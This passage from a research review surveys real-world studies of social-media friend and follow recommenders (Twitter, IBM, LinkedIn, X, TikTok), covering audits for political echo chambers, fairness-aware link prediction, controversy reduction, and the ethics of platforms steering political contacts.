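Studies of recommenders on real services are scarcer than simulations, which show what recommenders could do under stated assumptions. The main ones are several years old and come from Twitter in 2010, 2020 and 2022, LinkedIn in 2015 and 2019, and an internal network at IBM. They measured who gained followers, who found jobs, and how politically mixed people's contacts became, but not whether suggestions changed anyone's opinions.

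### Popular accounts gained most on Twitter

Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" to all users over about a week, starting on 30 July 2010. Su and colleagues, one of whom worked at Twitter, compared the four weeks before the introduction with the four weeks after. New follows rose from 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. The researchers attribute the increase to the feature because Twitter released no other major product at the time.

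Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before, by about 15% for those with up to 10,000 followers and about 50% for those with 100,000 or more. Records of suggestions from October 2015 do not support the explanation that large accounts gained more because Twitter suggested them disproportionately often. Suggestions per follower differed by at most a factor of two between small and large accounts, and were lowest for the largest.

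Large accounts had the advantage mainly because they grow more slowly, in percentage terms, without recommendations. Su and colleagues proved that a simple friend-of-friend recommender suggests accounts in proportion to their followers. This adds roughly the same percentage to every account, which is a larger boost relative to the usual growth of large accounts. Before the launch, accounts with more than a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%.

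Suppose suggestions add 0.05% a day to the follower counts of two accounts. The account with a million followers was gaining 1,000 a day and now gains 500 more, which raises its daily gain by 50%. The account with 500 followers was gaining 1.5 a day and now gains another 0.25, which raises its daily gain by 17%. These increases are close to the measured ones.

Large accounts probably grow slowly because their followers are followed by many of the same people. An account with a million followers had about 10 million distinct followers of followers, or ten for each follower. An account with 1,000 followers had about a million, or 1,000 for each follower. Users also favoured the most popular accounts directly, accepting suggestions of them at more than three times the average rate, perhaps because they recognised the names.

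The network as a whole changed less than individual accounts did. The share of new follows that went to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer fell from 75% to 71%, and the share that were returned fell from 38% to 36%. Before Twitter launched suggestions, 72% of new follows already completed a triangle, and afterwards 75% did. If suggestions had produced all the extra follows and every one had completed a triangle, the figure would have been about 77%. Even before Twitter automated the process, people were evidently finding most accounts through those they already followed. Suggestions did increase the number of triangles that the median new follow completed, from five to seven.

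Four weeks is a short time, and Su and colleagues warn that some of the extra follows would have happened later anyway. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the effect of suggestions on inequality reversed over time, so the result may not hold in later years. The researchers also note that without suggestions, users might have turned to general lists of recommended accounts, which could favour famous accounts even more. By 2015 Twitter had probably adjusted its system to show popular accounts less often, so the size of the effect on X today is unknown.

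### The same pattern inside IBM

A field study at IBM found a similar advantage for popular people on SocialBlue, the company's internal social network. In *The network effects of recommending social connections*, Daly, Geyer and Millen (2010) divided users into groups of about 600 and showed each group suggestions from only one of four algorithms, which included a friend-of-friend method and others that matched people by content. They then compared how links were distributed in each group, how tightly people's contacts clustered, and how active the users were.

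According to Su and colleagues' summary, people who were already popular gained disproportionately from the friend-of-friend method. This evidence complements the Twitter result because the IBM groups used the same service but saw different algorithms, whereas a before-and-after comparison is reliable only if nothing else changed. Daly and colleagues did not investigate why popular people gained. Their groups belonged to one network, so a suggestion in one group could affect people in another. A company's staff are also a much narrower population than Twitter's users.

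An earlier IBM study matched colleagues by content or by social links and measured which suggestions people liked. Daly and colleagues showed that the choice of algorithm also changes the shape of the resulting network.

### LinkedIn varied the strength of the ties it suggested

LinkedIn's experiments on job-finding are also the largest on how changing contact suggestions changes people's contacts. Sociologists have long credited weak ties, or distant acquaintances, with helping people find work. According to Scientific American, researchers led by Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn and Guillaume Saint-Jacques of MIT realised that the company's routine tests of different versions of People You May Know amounted to an experiment on these ties.

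LinkedIn's 2015 tests covered more than 4 million members and created 19 million connections. The 2019 tests covered more than 16 million members, who made about 2 billion connections and started 600,000 new jobs during the experiments. Some versions of the recommendation system led members to form more weak ties, and others fewer. The number of mutual connections was among the system's most important inputs, so LinkedIn could change the kind of contact people made by changing how it used that number. This is direct evidence that structural similarity affected which connections people made on a live service.

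The team measured the strength of a tie between members i and j before they connected:

strength = M / (D(i) + D(j) − M − 2)

M is the number of connections two members have in common, and D(i) and D(j) are their total numbers of connections. This is the Jaccard index, adjusted so that two linked members don't count each other. Two members with 500 connections each and ten in common have a strength of about 1%.

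The team used only the differences in ties that resulted from the random assignment to one version or another. Comparing members with many weak ties to members with few would be misleading, because people looking for work add more contacts. The team counted a job as passing along a tie when one member joined a company where the other had worked for at least a year, and the two had been connected for at least a year before the move.

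When the team measured tie strength by mutual connections, the benefit rose and then fell as ties became weaker, so moderately weak ties helped most. When it measured strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. According to MIT News, weak ties mattered more in digital industries, and strong ties mattered more in less digital ones.

The tests' measure of a job passing along a tie does not show that the contact helped. Weaker ties also do not necessarily bring political variety, since a former colleague with ten mutual contacts may be as likely as a close friend to share a member's politics. The tests ended in 2019, and LinkedIn does not publish how heavily it now weighs mutual connections.

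### An audit of Twitter's suggestions

*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) reports the first audit of the live "Who to Follow" service for political echo chambers. In an audit, researchers control a system's inputs and record its outputs, without needing to know how it works inside. This audit ran from September to December 2022, around the US midterm elections.

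The researchers created 20 Twitter accounts with plain names and blank profiles, two for each candidate in five close Senate races. Each account began by following its candidate. One account in each pair then followed accounts that Twitter suggested, four to six at a time, twice a day, skipping promoted accounts. The other ignored the suggestions. Twice a day, it took the 200 latest posts from the accounts it followed and followed six of the people they had retweeted, chosen at random but favouring those retweeted most often.

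The accounts only followed people. They didn't post, like or reply, partly because Duskin and colleagues did not want to spread misleading claims during an election. Each stopped once it followed as many accounts as a typical real follower of the same candidate, which took three to eight weeks. For comparison, the researchers sampled 100 recent followers of each candidate. In all, 928 of these followers still had accessible accounts.

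The team assigned an account to a political side if at least 80% of its election-related retweets of political influencers came from that side. It classified all other accounts as neutral, including those that rarely retweeted anything political.

| Starting candidate and source of friends | Friends on the candidate's side | Density | Reciprocity | Separate parts | Friends' posts about election rumours |
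|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat, Twitter's suggestions | 41% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 14 | 0.08% |
| Democrat, friends' retweets | 51% | 0.07 | 0.61 | 26 | 0.07% |
| Democrat, real followers | 47% | not measured | not measured | not measured | 0.11% |
| Republican, Twitter's suggestions | 20% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 18 | 0.21% |
| Republican, friends' retweets | 79% | 0.13 | 0.61 | 31 | 0.74% |
| Republican, real followers | 43% | not measured | not measured | not measured | 0.62% |

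Density is the proportion of possible follows among an account's friends that exist. At a density of 0.18, the average friend follows 18% of the others. Reciprocity is the proportion of follows that go both ways. The number of separate parts is the number of pieces the network of friends breaks into once the researchers remove their own account.

### Dense but politically mixed

Twitter's suggestions led accounts into something like an echo chamber by structural measures, but away from one by the political measure. Their friends followed one another more often, returned more follows, and formed fewer separate parts than the friends of accounts that followed people their friends retweeted. Accounts that began with a Republican ended with 20% right-leaning friends if they followed suggestions and 79% if they followed retweeted people. The difference was much smaller for accounts that began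 with a Democrat.

A neighbourhood can be densely connected without being like-minded, so a study that used density alone to detect echo chambers would have got the political result backwards. Duskin and colleagues' main conceptual point is this distinction between density and like-mindedness.

The density may not indicate a close community. The median account that Twitter suggested to Democrat-seeded accounts followed about 9,200 others and had almost 400,000 followers, compared with about 1,900 and 22,000 for the median account found through retweets. Accounts that follow thousands of people are likely to follow one another, even if they have little in common. Well-known journalists, athletes and entertainers who follow each other could produce a high density without sharing a cause.

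The description "mixed" is also less precise than it seems. Duskin and colleagues report the E–I index as a sign of ties across party lines, and its value was 0.61 for Republican-seeded accounts that followed Twitter's suggestions. The index takes that value if every friend who is not right-leaning, including neutral ones, counts as an outsider. The same calculation reproduces the published index for every other group except the Democrat-seeded accounts that followed suggestions, where Twitter's suspension of one account may explain the difference. A high value can therefore mean that an account's friends seldom talk about politics.

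An account whose friends post mostly about sport sees less from its own political side without seeing more from the other. Two of the Republican-seeded accounts that followed suggestions did end up with more left-leaning friends than right-leaning ones. But the researchers describe the suggested networks as less politically focused as well as more diverse.

Republican-seeded accounts were also exposed to fewer rumours when their networks grew through suggestions. In election week, 0.21% of their friends' posts concerned a false or misleading story about the election, compared with 0.74% for accounts that grew through retweets. For Democrat-seeded accounts, the way the network grew made little difference. These figures count every post the accounts could have seen, whether or not Twitter would have shown it to them.

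### What the comparison can establish

Because the audit only compares accounts that used the recommender with accounts that ignored it, it cannot show whether shared connections, interests or popularity produced the mixed networks. "Who to Follow" combined many sources in 2022, and the researchers could not switch any of them off. The blank accounts had also chosen no interests and liked no posts, so the system had little data on them beyond their follows. With so little data about a user, a recommender may fall back on widely popular accounts.

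The audit accounts were only a few weeks old, which could explain why the result looks different from the later French evidence on X, where volunteers had long histories for the system to learn from. The reconstruction of "Who to Follow" from those volunteers' data contained a strong left–right dimension, and removing it made the suggestions more politically varied. The studies also differ in country, date and method, so this explanation is a guess.

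The program behind the retweet accounts picks at random from friends' retweets. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a later study of which accounts Twitter made visible, describes these accounts as expanding according to user preferences, but the preferences are those of the friends. Because people mostly retweet what they agree with, the comparison is between Twitter's suggestions and a fairly partisan way of finding people, which makes the suggestions look more diverse than a neutral comparison might.

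Real followers are a better guide to normal use. Their networks were more like-minded than networks built from suggestions and, for Republicans, much less like-minded than networks built from retweets. But many of these people had presumably used "Who to Follow" themselves, so their networks are not a baseline free of its influence.

Unlike real users, the accounts accepted every suggestion. Suppose a Republican accepted right-leaning suggestions three times as readily as all others, roughly the partisan preference found in the follow-back experiments. A list with 20% right-leaning accounts would then produce 42% right-leaning friends, almost exactly the share among real followers. The same rule would give Democrats 67% left-leaning friends, far above the real 47%. The match for Republicans may be luck, but the calculation shows that even a mild preference among users could easily undo the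 variety in a list.

Chance is a large factor with five accounts in a group, since each account started from a single friend and its early picks influenced all the later ones. Twitter also temporarily stopped some accounts from following people. The audit is even more limited as a test of the models. In the work of Santos and colleagues, suggestions based on shared friends divide a population after many rounds in which everybody's links and opinions change. Twenty silent accounts inside an existing network could not show such an effect in a few weeks.

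### Why the list of friends matters

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the feeds of 18 of the same accounts from 2 to 25 November 2022. Twice a day, each account collected the first 50 posts from Twitter's algorithmic feed and the first 50 from the chronological feed of followed accounts, about 90,000 posts in total.

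The team scored each author from −1 (left-leaning) to +1 (right-leaning). Compared with the time-ordered feed, the algorithmic feed moved the average score 0.12 to the right. Having mostly right-leaning friends instead of mostly left-leaning ones moved it 1.54 to the right. The accounts a user followed thus affected the slant of the feed far more than Twitter's ranking of posts did, which is a reason to study suggested accounts as closely as suggested posts.

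Accounts with right-leaning friends saw at least one election rumour in 28% of their sessions on the algorithmic feed, compared with 14% on the time-ordered one. The accounts never reacted to a post, so the feed had less information for personalising posts than it would for most active users, and the gap between the two effects may be smaller for those users.

Neither paper measured effects on opinions. *Consensus or conflict?*, the review of 60 studies published between 2020 and 2025, finds that this gap is common. It reports more extensive and more direct evidence that recommenders change what people see than that they polarize attitudes.

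### Unfollowing as a rival cause

Networks can also become like-minded without a recommender, as people drop friends. In *Polarized information ecosystems can reorganize social networks via information cascades*, Tokita, Guess and Tarnita (2021) studied a case of this where nobody knows anyone else's politics.

In the model, each person belongs to one of two political groups and trusts one of two news sources. Both sources report the same stories but may rate their importance differently. People often hear of a story through friends, and they react if the share of friends who have reacted exceeds their personal threshold. Later, one person who reacted checks their trusted source. If the story did not deserve a reaction by that source's standard, the person drops one of the friends who reacted.

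Suppose Ana reacts to news that she rates above 0.3 in importance, or when more than 30% of her friends react. Two of her five friends are angry about a story, so she reacts too. Then she finds that her own source rates the story at 0.2, and she drops one of the two angry friends. That friend probably follows the other source, where the story was prominent, so Ana has probably removed a political opponent without knowing it.

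New ties in the model form at random, yet people still end up sorted by politics unless the two sources agree almost perfectly about what matters. The sorting barely changed when new ties formed between people who had reacted alike, so dropped ties caused most of it. People who react easily end up among their own side, while those who seldom react keep friends on both sides. Because of the sorting, people who react easily avoid stories they would consider trivial but also miss more of the stories they would consider important.

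Tokita and colleagues then looked for the pattern on Twitter over six weeks in August and September 2020. They tracked 1,000 followers of each of four news outlets. CBS News and USA Today represented sources with similar coverage, and Vox and the Washington Examiner represented those with divergent coverage. The researchers recorded who unfollowed each tracked user and checked whether people of the opposite ideology did so more often than their share of the user's followers would predict.

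Users who followed Vox or the Washington Examiner lost ties to users of the opposite ideology more often than expected by chance (p = 0.002). For users who followed CBS News or USA Today, the rate did not differ clearly from chance. The evidence for a difference between the two pairs was weaker (p = 0.06, one-sided test), and the estimated effect was small. The order of the four outlets fits the model, since losses were highest for followers of Vox, whose coverage diverged most from a news-agency standard, and lowest for followers of USA Today, whose coverage diverged least.

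These data cannot establish the mechanism. The study tracked who unfollowed the outlets' followers, but did not observe whether anyone checked a story and regretted their reaction to it. Followers of partisan outlets may also be more outspoken, and opponents may unfollow them because those people's political views are clear. That would be ordinary political unfollowing, which the model deliberately leaves out.

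Unfollowing is also much rarer than following, as Tokita and colleagues point out. In most of the simulations described earlier, users drop a friend every time they gain one. The finding by Cinus and colleagues that selective dropping has a larger effect than the recommender depends on that exchange, so it probably overstates the effect of dropping on a service where people mostly add accounts. Even rare unfollowing could add up over several years, though, particularly if users drop people they disagree with and the service replaces them with people they agree with.

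The audit accounts never unfollowed anybody, so the audit could not measure the effect of selective unfollowing. The real followers' friends were more like-minded than the accounts Twitter suggested, perhaps partly because the followers accepted suggestions selectively, unfollowed selectively or found accounts through their own searches. Separating these causes would require records of what Twitter showed to real users, which suggestions they accepted and whom they later unfollowed.

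### Auditing X and TikTok since 2022

Duskin and colleagues say nobody can now repeat their 2022 audit as they ran it, because Twitter has changed the interface researchers used to collect data. Twitter's users, feed algorithm and content rules have also changed since Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The audit therefore describes the service as it was shortly before these changes, and later studies can use it as a baseline.

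Ye, Luceri and Ferrara later ran a larger audit of X, using 120 automated accounts during the 2024 US presidential election. They found that right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed posts to people who did not follow the accounts that wrote them (*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*). The audit covered posts, not follow recommendations, though users find some accounts to follow through such posts. Duskin and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that Ye's accounts followed only media organisations and political figures, whereas their own could follow anybody.

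Choices of this kind can decide an audit's conclusion. *Auditing the audits* tests this with a simulated Twitter-like service built from the recorded feeds of French volunteers. It finds that results depend on how many friends the test accounts have and how long they scroll. In 2020, Bartley and colleagues audited Twitter's feed with accounts that each had 55 to 59 friends from a prepared list. Duskin and colleagues avoided the problem with friend counts by matching the number of friends to that of real followers.

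An audit's results also depend on the politics of its test users. In the simulation, ranking posts by expected engagement seemed to favour the mainstream right when the researchers pooled all users. When they separated users by politics, the ranking favoured whatever each group already preferred. A similar error could arise with suggested accounts if an audit averaged over left-wing and right-wing users who received opposite lists.

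Newer test accounts behave more like people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) gives each account a persona and uses a language model to process every post in its feed and choose whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. The model is instructed to respond actively at least once in every five posts, so that the platform has data to learn from. Such accounts could show how a feed leads to follows, which the silent accounts of 2022 could not. However, the model has no memory of its earlier choices, so an account cannot lose interest in a subject after seeing it repeatedly or stop following people because it already follows too many.

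Platforms also resist automated accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date. TikTok banned five of the study's accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the audit could not run. A later check found that TikTok had an almost complete record of what the accounts had watched, but for most accounts it showed none of the likes and follows they had made.

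The same gap appeared for people who used TikTok only through its website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app registered normally. Researchers auditing follow suggestions through the website could therefore record dozens of follows that TikTok never counted, see no change in the suggestions, and wrongly conclude that following people doesn't affect them.

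## Suggesting less similar people: gains and costs

In simulations, linking users who share few friends moderated opinions, and so did combining strict matching by opinion with a weak structural signal. A platform that wanted this effect would still have to decide which less similar people to suggest and how much accuracy to give up. Researchers disagree about what makes a link valuable and have proposed several objectives for the ranking.

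### Variety within a list

The mildest change keeps the usual scores but discourages lists of near-identical people. A common method builds the list one name at a time, giving each remaining candidate j the score:

score(j) = (1 − λ) × relevance(j) + λ × average distance between j and the people already on the list

The setting λ controls how much variety counts. Suppose a colleague ranks first among a user's candidates. A second colleague has a relevance of 0.85 and a distance of 0.1 from the first, while a member of the user's choir has a relevance of 0.5 and a distance of 0.9. With λ at 0, the second colleague comes next. With λ at 0.5, the second colleague scores 0.48 and the choir member 0.70, so the choir member comes next.

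In *Do Recommender Systems Make Social Media More Susceptible to Misinformation Spreaders?*, Tommasel and Menczer (2022) distinguish diversity, which is how much the people on a list differ from each other, from novelty, which is how much they differ from people the user already knows. Ten members of one unfamiliar choir would be novel but not diverse. They calculate both measures from what people post or which communities people interact with. The choice of data matters because a list can mix employers, hobbies and circles of friends and still contain supporters of only one party.

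### Fairness between groups

Other researchers define the groups first and ask whether predicted links keep them apart. Masrour, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Bursting the Filter Bubble*, start from modularity, a standard measure of how strongly a network's links stay inside groups:

Q = share of links within groups − share expected if people kept their number of friends but linked at random

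If two parties have equal numbers of links and 75% of friendships stay within a party, Q is 0.75 − 0.5, or 0.25. Their objective is the proportional fall in Q:

modularity reduction = (Q of the real network − Q of the predicted network) / Q of the real network

If the predicted links raised the share of cross-party friendships from 25% to 35%, Q would fall to 0.15 and the reduction would be 0.4. A negative reduction means the predicted links separate the groups more than the real network does.

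Masrour and colleagues tried two ways to raise this figure. The simpler one takes the finished predictions of any method and reverses the 3% whose reversal lowers modularity most. The other, called FLIP, changes the learning itself. It gives each user a learned position, as node2vec does, and trains a second model to guess from two positions whether the users belong to the same group. The positions are adjusted to minimise:

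0.9 × error in predicting who appears on the same random walks − 0.1 × error in guessing "same group" + 0.2 × error in predicting links

Because of the minus sign, positions that reveal group membership count as worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had a similar aim when they removed the left–right direction from their finished map of X.

The groups in these tests were men and women, not political camps. Accuracy is on the same scale as in VK's tests, where guessing scores 0.5.

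| Method | Facebook: accuracy | Facebook: modularity reduction | Google+: accuracy | Google+: modularity reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamic–Adar | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.87 | −0.30 |
| Adamic–Adar, 3% reversed | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.37 |
| Learned positions (DeepWalk) | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Learned positions, 3% reversed | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| FLIP | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

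Reversing predictions lowered accuracy by between zero and about five points. On Facebook, FLIP was nine points less accurate than the best method. On Google+, the reduction was above 1, which means that the predicted network had fewer same-gender links than chance would produce, so reversing even 3% of predictions overshot the goal. The Facebook network was also easy to mix, since 5.3% of same-gender pairs were friends compared with 4.7% of mixed pairs, a much smaller gap than is usual between political camps.

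Masrour and colleagues argue that scores based on shared neighbours reinforce existing separation, because people in the same group have similar neighbourhoods. Their own results are less clear, because Adamic–Adar, one such score, mixed the sexes on Facebook but separated them on Google+.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FairLP*, alter the network before a model learns from it, balancing links within and between groups, so the method works with any recommender. They report a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than earlier methods.

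A common fairness standard requires a recommender to treat pairs within a group and pairs from different groups alike. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) argues for going beyond this kind of parity, and *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) is a reproducibility study on the same subject. One weakness of the standard is that it can miss the exclusion of a particular group. With three groups, for example, a service could link the first two often and never suggest anyone from the third to the others, and its overall rate of suggestions between groups might still look fair.

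### Links that reduce controversy

Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views*, need no group labels. They take the Twitter users who discussed a disputed topic, connect each user to the people they retweeted, and let an algorithm split the resulting network into two sides. Then they calculate a controversy score from random walks that keep restarting on one side:

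controversy = sum over both sides of [ share of time a walk spends at its own side's most retweeted accounts − share of time it spends at the other side's ]

The aim is to find the few new links that lower this score most. Garimella and colleagues consider an idealised case in which each side has one leader, whom everyone else on that side retweets. If walks restart with a probability of 15% at each step and the sides are very large, their formulas give a score of 0.92 when the sides are separate. A link from one leader to the other lowers it to 0.51. A link from an ordinary member to the opposing leader barely changes the score, because few walks pass through that member.

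But leaders seldom endorse their opponents. A version of the method therefore multiplies each link's benefit by the chance that the user accepts it:

expected reduction = P(u accepts v) × fall in controversy if u links to v

Suggesting a link that would lower the score by 0.10 but has a 1% chance of acceptance gives an expected reduction of 0.001, compared with 0.003 for a link that would lower it by 0.03 and has a 10% chance. Garimella and colleagues estimate the chance of acceptance by placing each user on a scale from one side to the other and counting how often users at one position retweeted users at another after seeing their posts.

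On Obamacare, the version that ignores acceptance proposed linking Mitt Romney to Barack Obama. On gun control, the version that considers acceptance proposed linking a campaign for tighter laws to a conservative radio host. This second version chose accounts with fewer followers (a median of about 36,000, compared with 51,000 for the first), and the accounts it paired had more retweeters in common.

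In ten Twitter controversies, users' positions in the dispute predicted who would retweet whom with an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.60 for Adamic–Adar, which scores shared connections. In heated arguments, opinion similarity therefore seems to be a much better guide than shared connections to which suggestions users will accept, so suggesting people from the other side would make recommendations less relevant. However, retweets imply agreement more strongly than follows do. Nobody showed the suggestions to users, so the fall in controversy is only a calculated estimate.

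### The cost in relevance

Whether useful suggestions and peaceful ones are the same is the subject of Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*. They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person has an inner opinion s that never changes and an expressed opinion z. People repeatedly average their inner opinion with what their friends express, until:

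z(i) = [ s(i) + Σ z(j) ] / (1 + number of i's friends), added up over i's friends j

Unlike the opinion rule with fading, this one cannot make people more extreme than the population's inner opinions. Wang and Kleinberg define conflict as the sum of two parts:

disagreement = Σ [ z(i) − z(j) ]², added up over every link

polarization = Σ [ z(i) − average z ]², added up over every person

In this model, two strangers with inner opinions of +1 and −1 express those opinions unchanged, so polarization is 2, disagreement is 0 and conflict is 2. If they become friends, they express +1/3 and −1/3. Disagreement rises to 0.44 because they now have someone to disagree with, but polarization falls to 0.22 and conflict to 0.67.

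Wang and Kleinberg proved that adding a link never raises conflict in this model, whoever it joins:

change in conflict = − [ z(i) − z(j) ]² / [ 1 + r(i, j) ]

Here r measures how far apart two people are in the network, and it is smaller when many short routes connect them. The best link therefore joins people who are close in the network but express very different opinions. The difference in opinion matters far more than network distance. If both people have 20 friends, r can't exceed about 0.18, so network distance changes the result by less than a fifth, while doubling the difference in opinion quadruples it.

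Under the formula, ranking by opinion similarity picks the pairs whose connection would reduce conflict least. Ranking by shared connections can also reduce conflict if it sometimes finds friends of friends who disagree. Wang and Kleinberg found that when the topic of dispute is unknown in advance, the best links join people who are in different communities but well connected through others.

The theorem covers only added links. By the same formula, removing a link never lowers conflict, so the net effect could go either way in simulations where each new friend replaces an old one.

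To test real recommenders, Wang and Kleinberg hid 100 links in each of two networks, one from Reddit and one from Twitter, and mixed them with 100 to 1,000 pairs of people who were not linked. Each of 13 methods divided a fixed total weight among all the pairs. Seven were formulas such as the Jaccard index and personalised PageRank, five were learned models, and one was a solver that minimised conflict and ignored relevance. Only weight placed on the hidden links was added to the network, as if users had declined every other recommendation. Each method's score was its reduction in conflict as a share of the greatest possible reduction.

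A type of graph neural network scored 0.95 on Reddit in the easiest setting, while the Jaccard index mostly stayed below 0.2. Some, but not all, of the more accurate methods were better at reducing conflict. The solver was the worst of the 13 methods at finding real links, yet it usually reduced conflict most, because the few real links it found were very effective. A service that used the solver would mostly show users people they don't want to know.

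The partial agreement between accuracy and conflict reduction is limited evidence that the two goals are compatible. Every added link reduces conflict in this model and only real links count, so a method that finds more real links has a built-in advantage. The hidden links were also ties that people had already formed, so the test provides little evidence about ties that would form only because of a suggestion.

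Wang and Kleinberg point out a further cost. Earlier researchers defined unhappiness in this model as disagreement with friends plus the distance between what people think and what they express. Conflict and unhappiness always add up to the same total, so any change to the network that lowers conflict raises unhappiness. In the example of the two strangers, conflict falls from 2 to 0.67 and unhappiness rises from 0 to 1.33. The trade-off depends on counting a change in what people express as a burden, which is reasonable for someone who gives in to pressure but not for someone who has been persuaded.

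### Contact with the other side

Wang and Kleinberg chose the model partly because many experiments with people have confirmed its predictions. But in the model, friends always pull each other's opinions closer. In *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, Gezha and Kozitsin (2026) describe the evidence as mixed: laboratory experiments typically find that people's opinions converge, whereas observational studies of online networks suggest that people ignore distant views or move away from them.

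In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) offered Democrats and Republicans on Twitter $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. The researchers surveyed people's policy views before and after on a seven-point scale. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative (p = 0.008), and the estimated effect on those who followed the messages most closely was 0.60 points. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change.

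In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the opposing side reduced hostility towards the other party, but there was no evidence that an outlet's slant changed political opinions. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* presents this experiment and Bail and colleagues' as having contrary findings. They conflict less than that suggests, because the improvement Levy found was in feelings about a party, while the worsening Bail and colleagues found was in views on policy.

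Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets with opposing views, even after they had subscribed to those outlets. A platform that suggested more varied contacts could therefore undo much of the effect if its feed showed fewer of those contacts' posts.

Both experiments are relevant to the opinion signal because they gave participants sources that disagreed with them. But those sources were institutions and public figures, not potential friends. Bail and colleagues note that such elites are more polarized than ordinary voters and that a dislike of elites might explain the backlash.

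Balietti, Getoor and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing opinion polarization*, tested something closer to a friend suggestion. They collected essays by ordinary Americans on whether the government should redistribute wealth, then matched each of 1,068 other people with one writer. The writer had either much or little in common with the participant in hobbies, background and other non-political respects, and either agreed or disagreed with them about redistribution. Before reading the essay, participants saw a profile of what they had in common with the writer.

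On average, participants moved towards the writer's view, and polarization fell. Even those with strong opinions became more moderate after reading someone who disagreed with them, while those who read someone who agreed became more extreme. Being similar to the writer made participants expect to feel closer to the writer. Those who felt strongly connected were 19 percentage points more likely to end up nearer the writer's position than those who felt no connection.

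A recommender could imitate the experiment by Balietti and colleagues, which combined similar interests with different opinions. The experiment's weak point is its evidence that closeness makes people more open to an argument. It assigned likeness at random, but not the feeling of closeness, and being open to an argument may itself make people feel closer to its author. Reading an opponent's essay also reduced closeness by much more than reading an ally's essay raised it. On a real service, some people would respond by unfollowing, and the Brazilian follow-back experiment suggests that many might never accept the recommendation.

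None of these three experiments varied shared connections. The 2025 field experiment on X did, but it measured follow-backs, not opinions. So researchers have only used models so far to study whether a mutual friend softens an encounter with someone who holds opposing views.

### More spreaders of misinformation

Suggesting more distant people can also introduce users to harmful accounts. Tommasel and Menczer examined this with 20,154 Twitter users who discussed claims about COVID-19 in 2020. They called a user a spreader if more than half of the user's tweets in the data matched claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Each recommender suggested ten people per user. In the simulation, each suggestion replaced the user's oldest link, and a user switched between spreader and non-spreader when several randomly chosen contacts were all of the other type.

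| Source of new links | Spreaders among the people suggested | Spreaders at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Users' real later interactions | 18% | 35% |
| Friends of friends | 20% | 37% |
| Shared contacts, discounting popular ones | 16% | 37% |
| Popular accounts | 16% | 37% |
| Similar posts | 37% | 20% |
| Random | 38% | 4% |

The two methods with the most varied lists suggested about twice as many spreaders as the other methods, but ended with the fewest spreaders. Neither method was designed for diversity. Matching by similar posts predicted users' later interactions no better than random choice did, so its results are weak evidence about interest similarity.

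Random lists contained many spreaders mainly because 41% of users in the data behind the suggestions were spreaders. The most popular accounts were mostly not spreaders, so the other lists contained fewer. Tommasel and Menczer explain the fall at the end by the spreaders' isolation from each other, which meant they could rarely surround a user. But before that, these two methods turned 52% of users into spreaders for at least one step, and a false belief about a disease can do harm in that time.

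The final decline also depends on which group starts in the majority. The simulation treats spreading falsehoods as one of two opinions, with nothing to favour the truth, and it began with somewhat more non-spreaders. Tommasel and Menczer acknowledge that if spreaders had been the majority, the recommenders would have promoted spreading falsehoods instead.

Studies of recommending news rather than people also favour variety. Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023), in *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, found that popularity-based and network-based methods contributed most to the spread of misinformation. In the simulations in *Analyzing the interplay between diversity of news recommendations*, more varied lists reduced that spread.

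### Should platforms steer political ties?

The first argument for suggesting less similar people is that platforms already influence whom users meet. A ranking trained on accepted suggestions picks up users' preference for their own side, so a platform that leaves the ranking unchanged is also deciding who meets whom.

However, a company that decides which citizens should meet has a power that nobody elected it to use, and the same tool can serve other ends. In Gezha and Kozitsin's model, a ranking system controls how likely people with given opinions are to interact, and the researchers calculate how to adjust those probabilities over time to reach a chosen distribution of opinions. They use the same method to target a moderate population in one scenario and a population at one end of the spectrum in another. Outsiders therefore have little reason to trust a platform's promise to reduce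 polarization unless they can check what its ranking optimizes.

Even a sincere attempt at balance may favour one side. Balietti and colleagues balanced their essays for and against redistribution, yet overall support for it rose by 0.47 on a scale from −27 to +27. In Bail and colleagues' experiment, only Republicans' views clearly changed.

Recommending people with opposing views also raises a privacy problem. It requires a record of each user's politics, stated or inferred, so the European consent rule applies. Garimella and colleagues' method needs only retweets, but it still assigns every user a position in the dispute. Recommending people from other workplaces or communities, or with other interests, requires no such label, so it is much easier to defend, but it does not guarantee that users will meet anyone who disagrees with them.

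Asking for users' consent would answer most of the objection. Balietti and colleagues point to projects such as My Country Talks and Braver Angels, which bring strangers together to argue about politics and have had encouraging results. A platform could offer suggestions of less similar people as an optional setting, though those who turned it on would probably already be willing to hear the other side.
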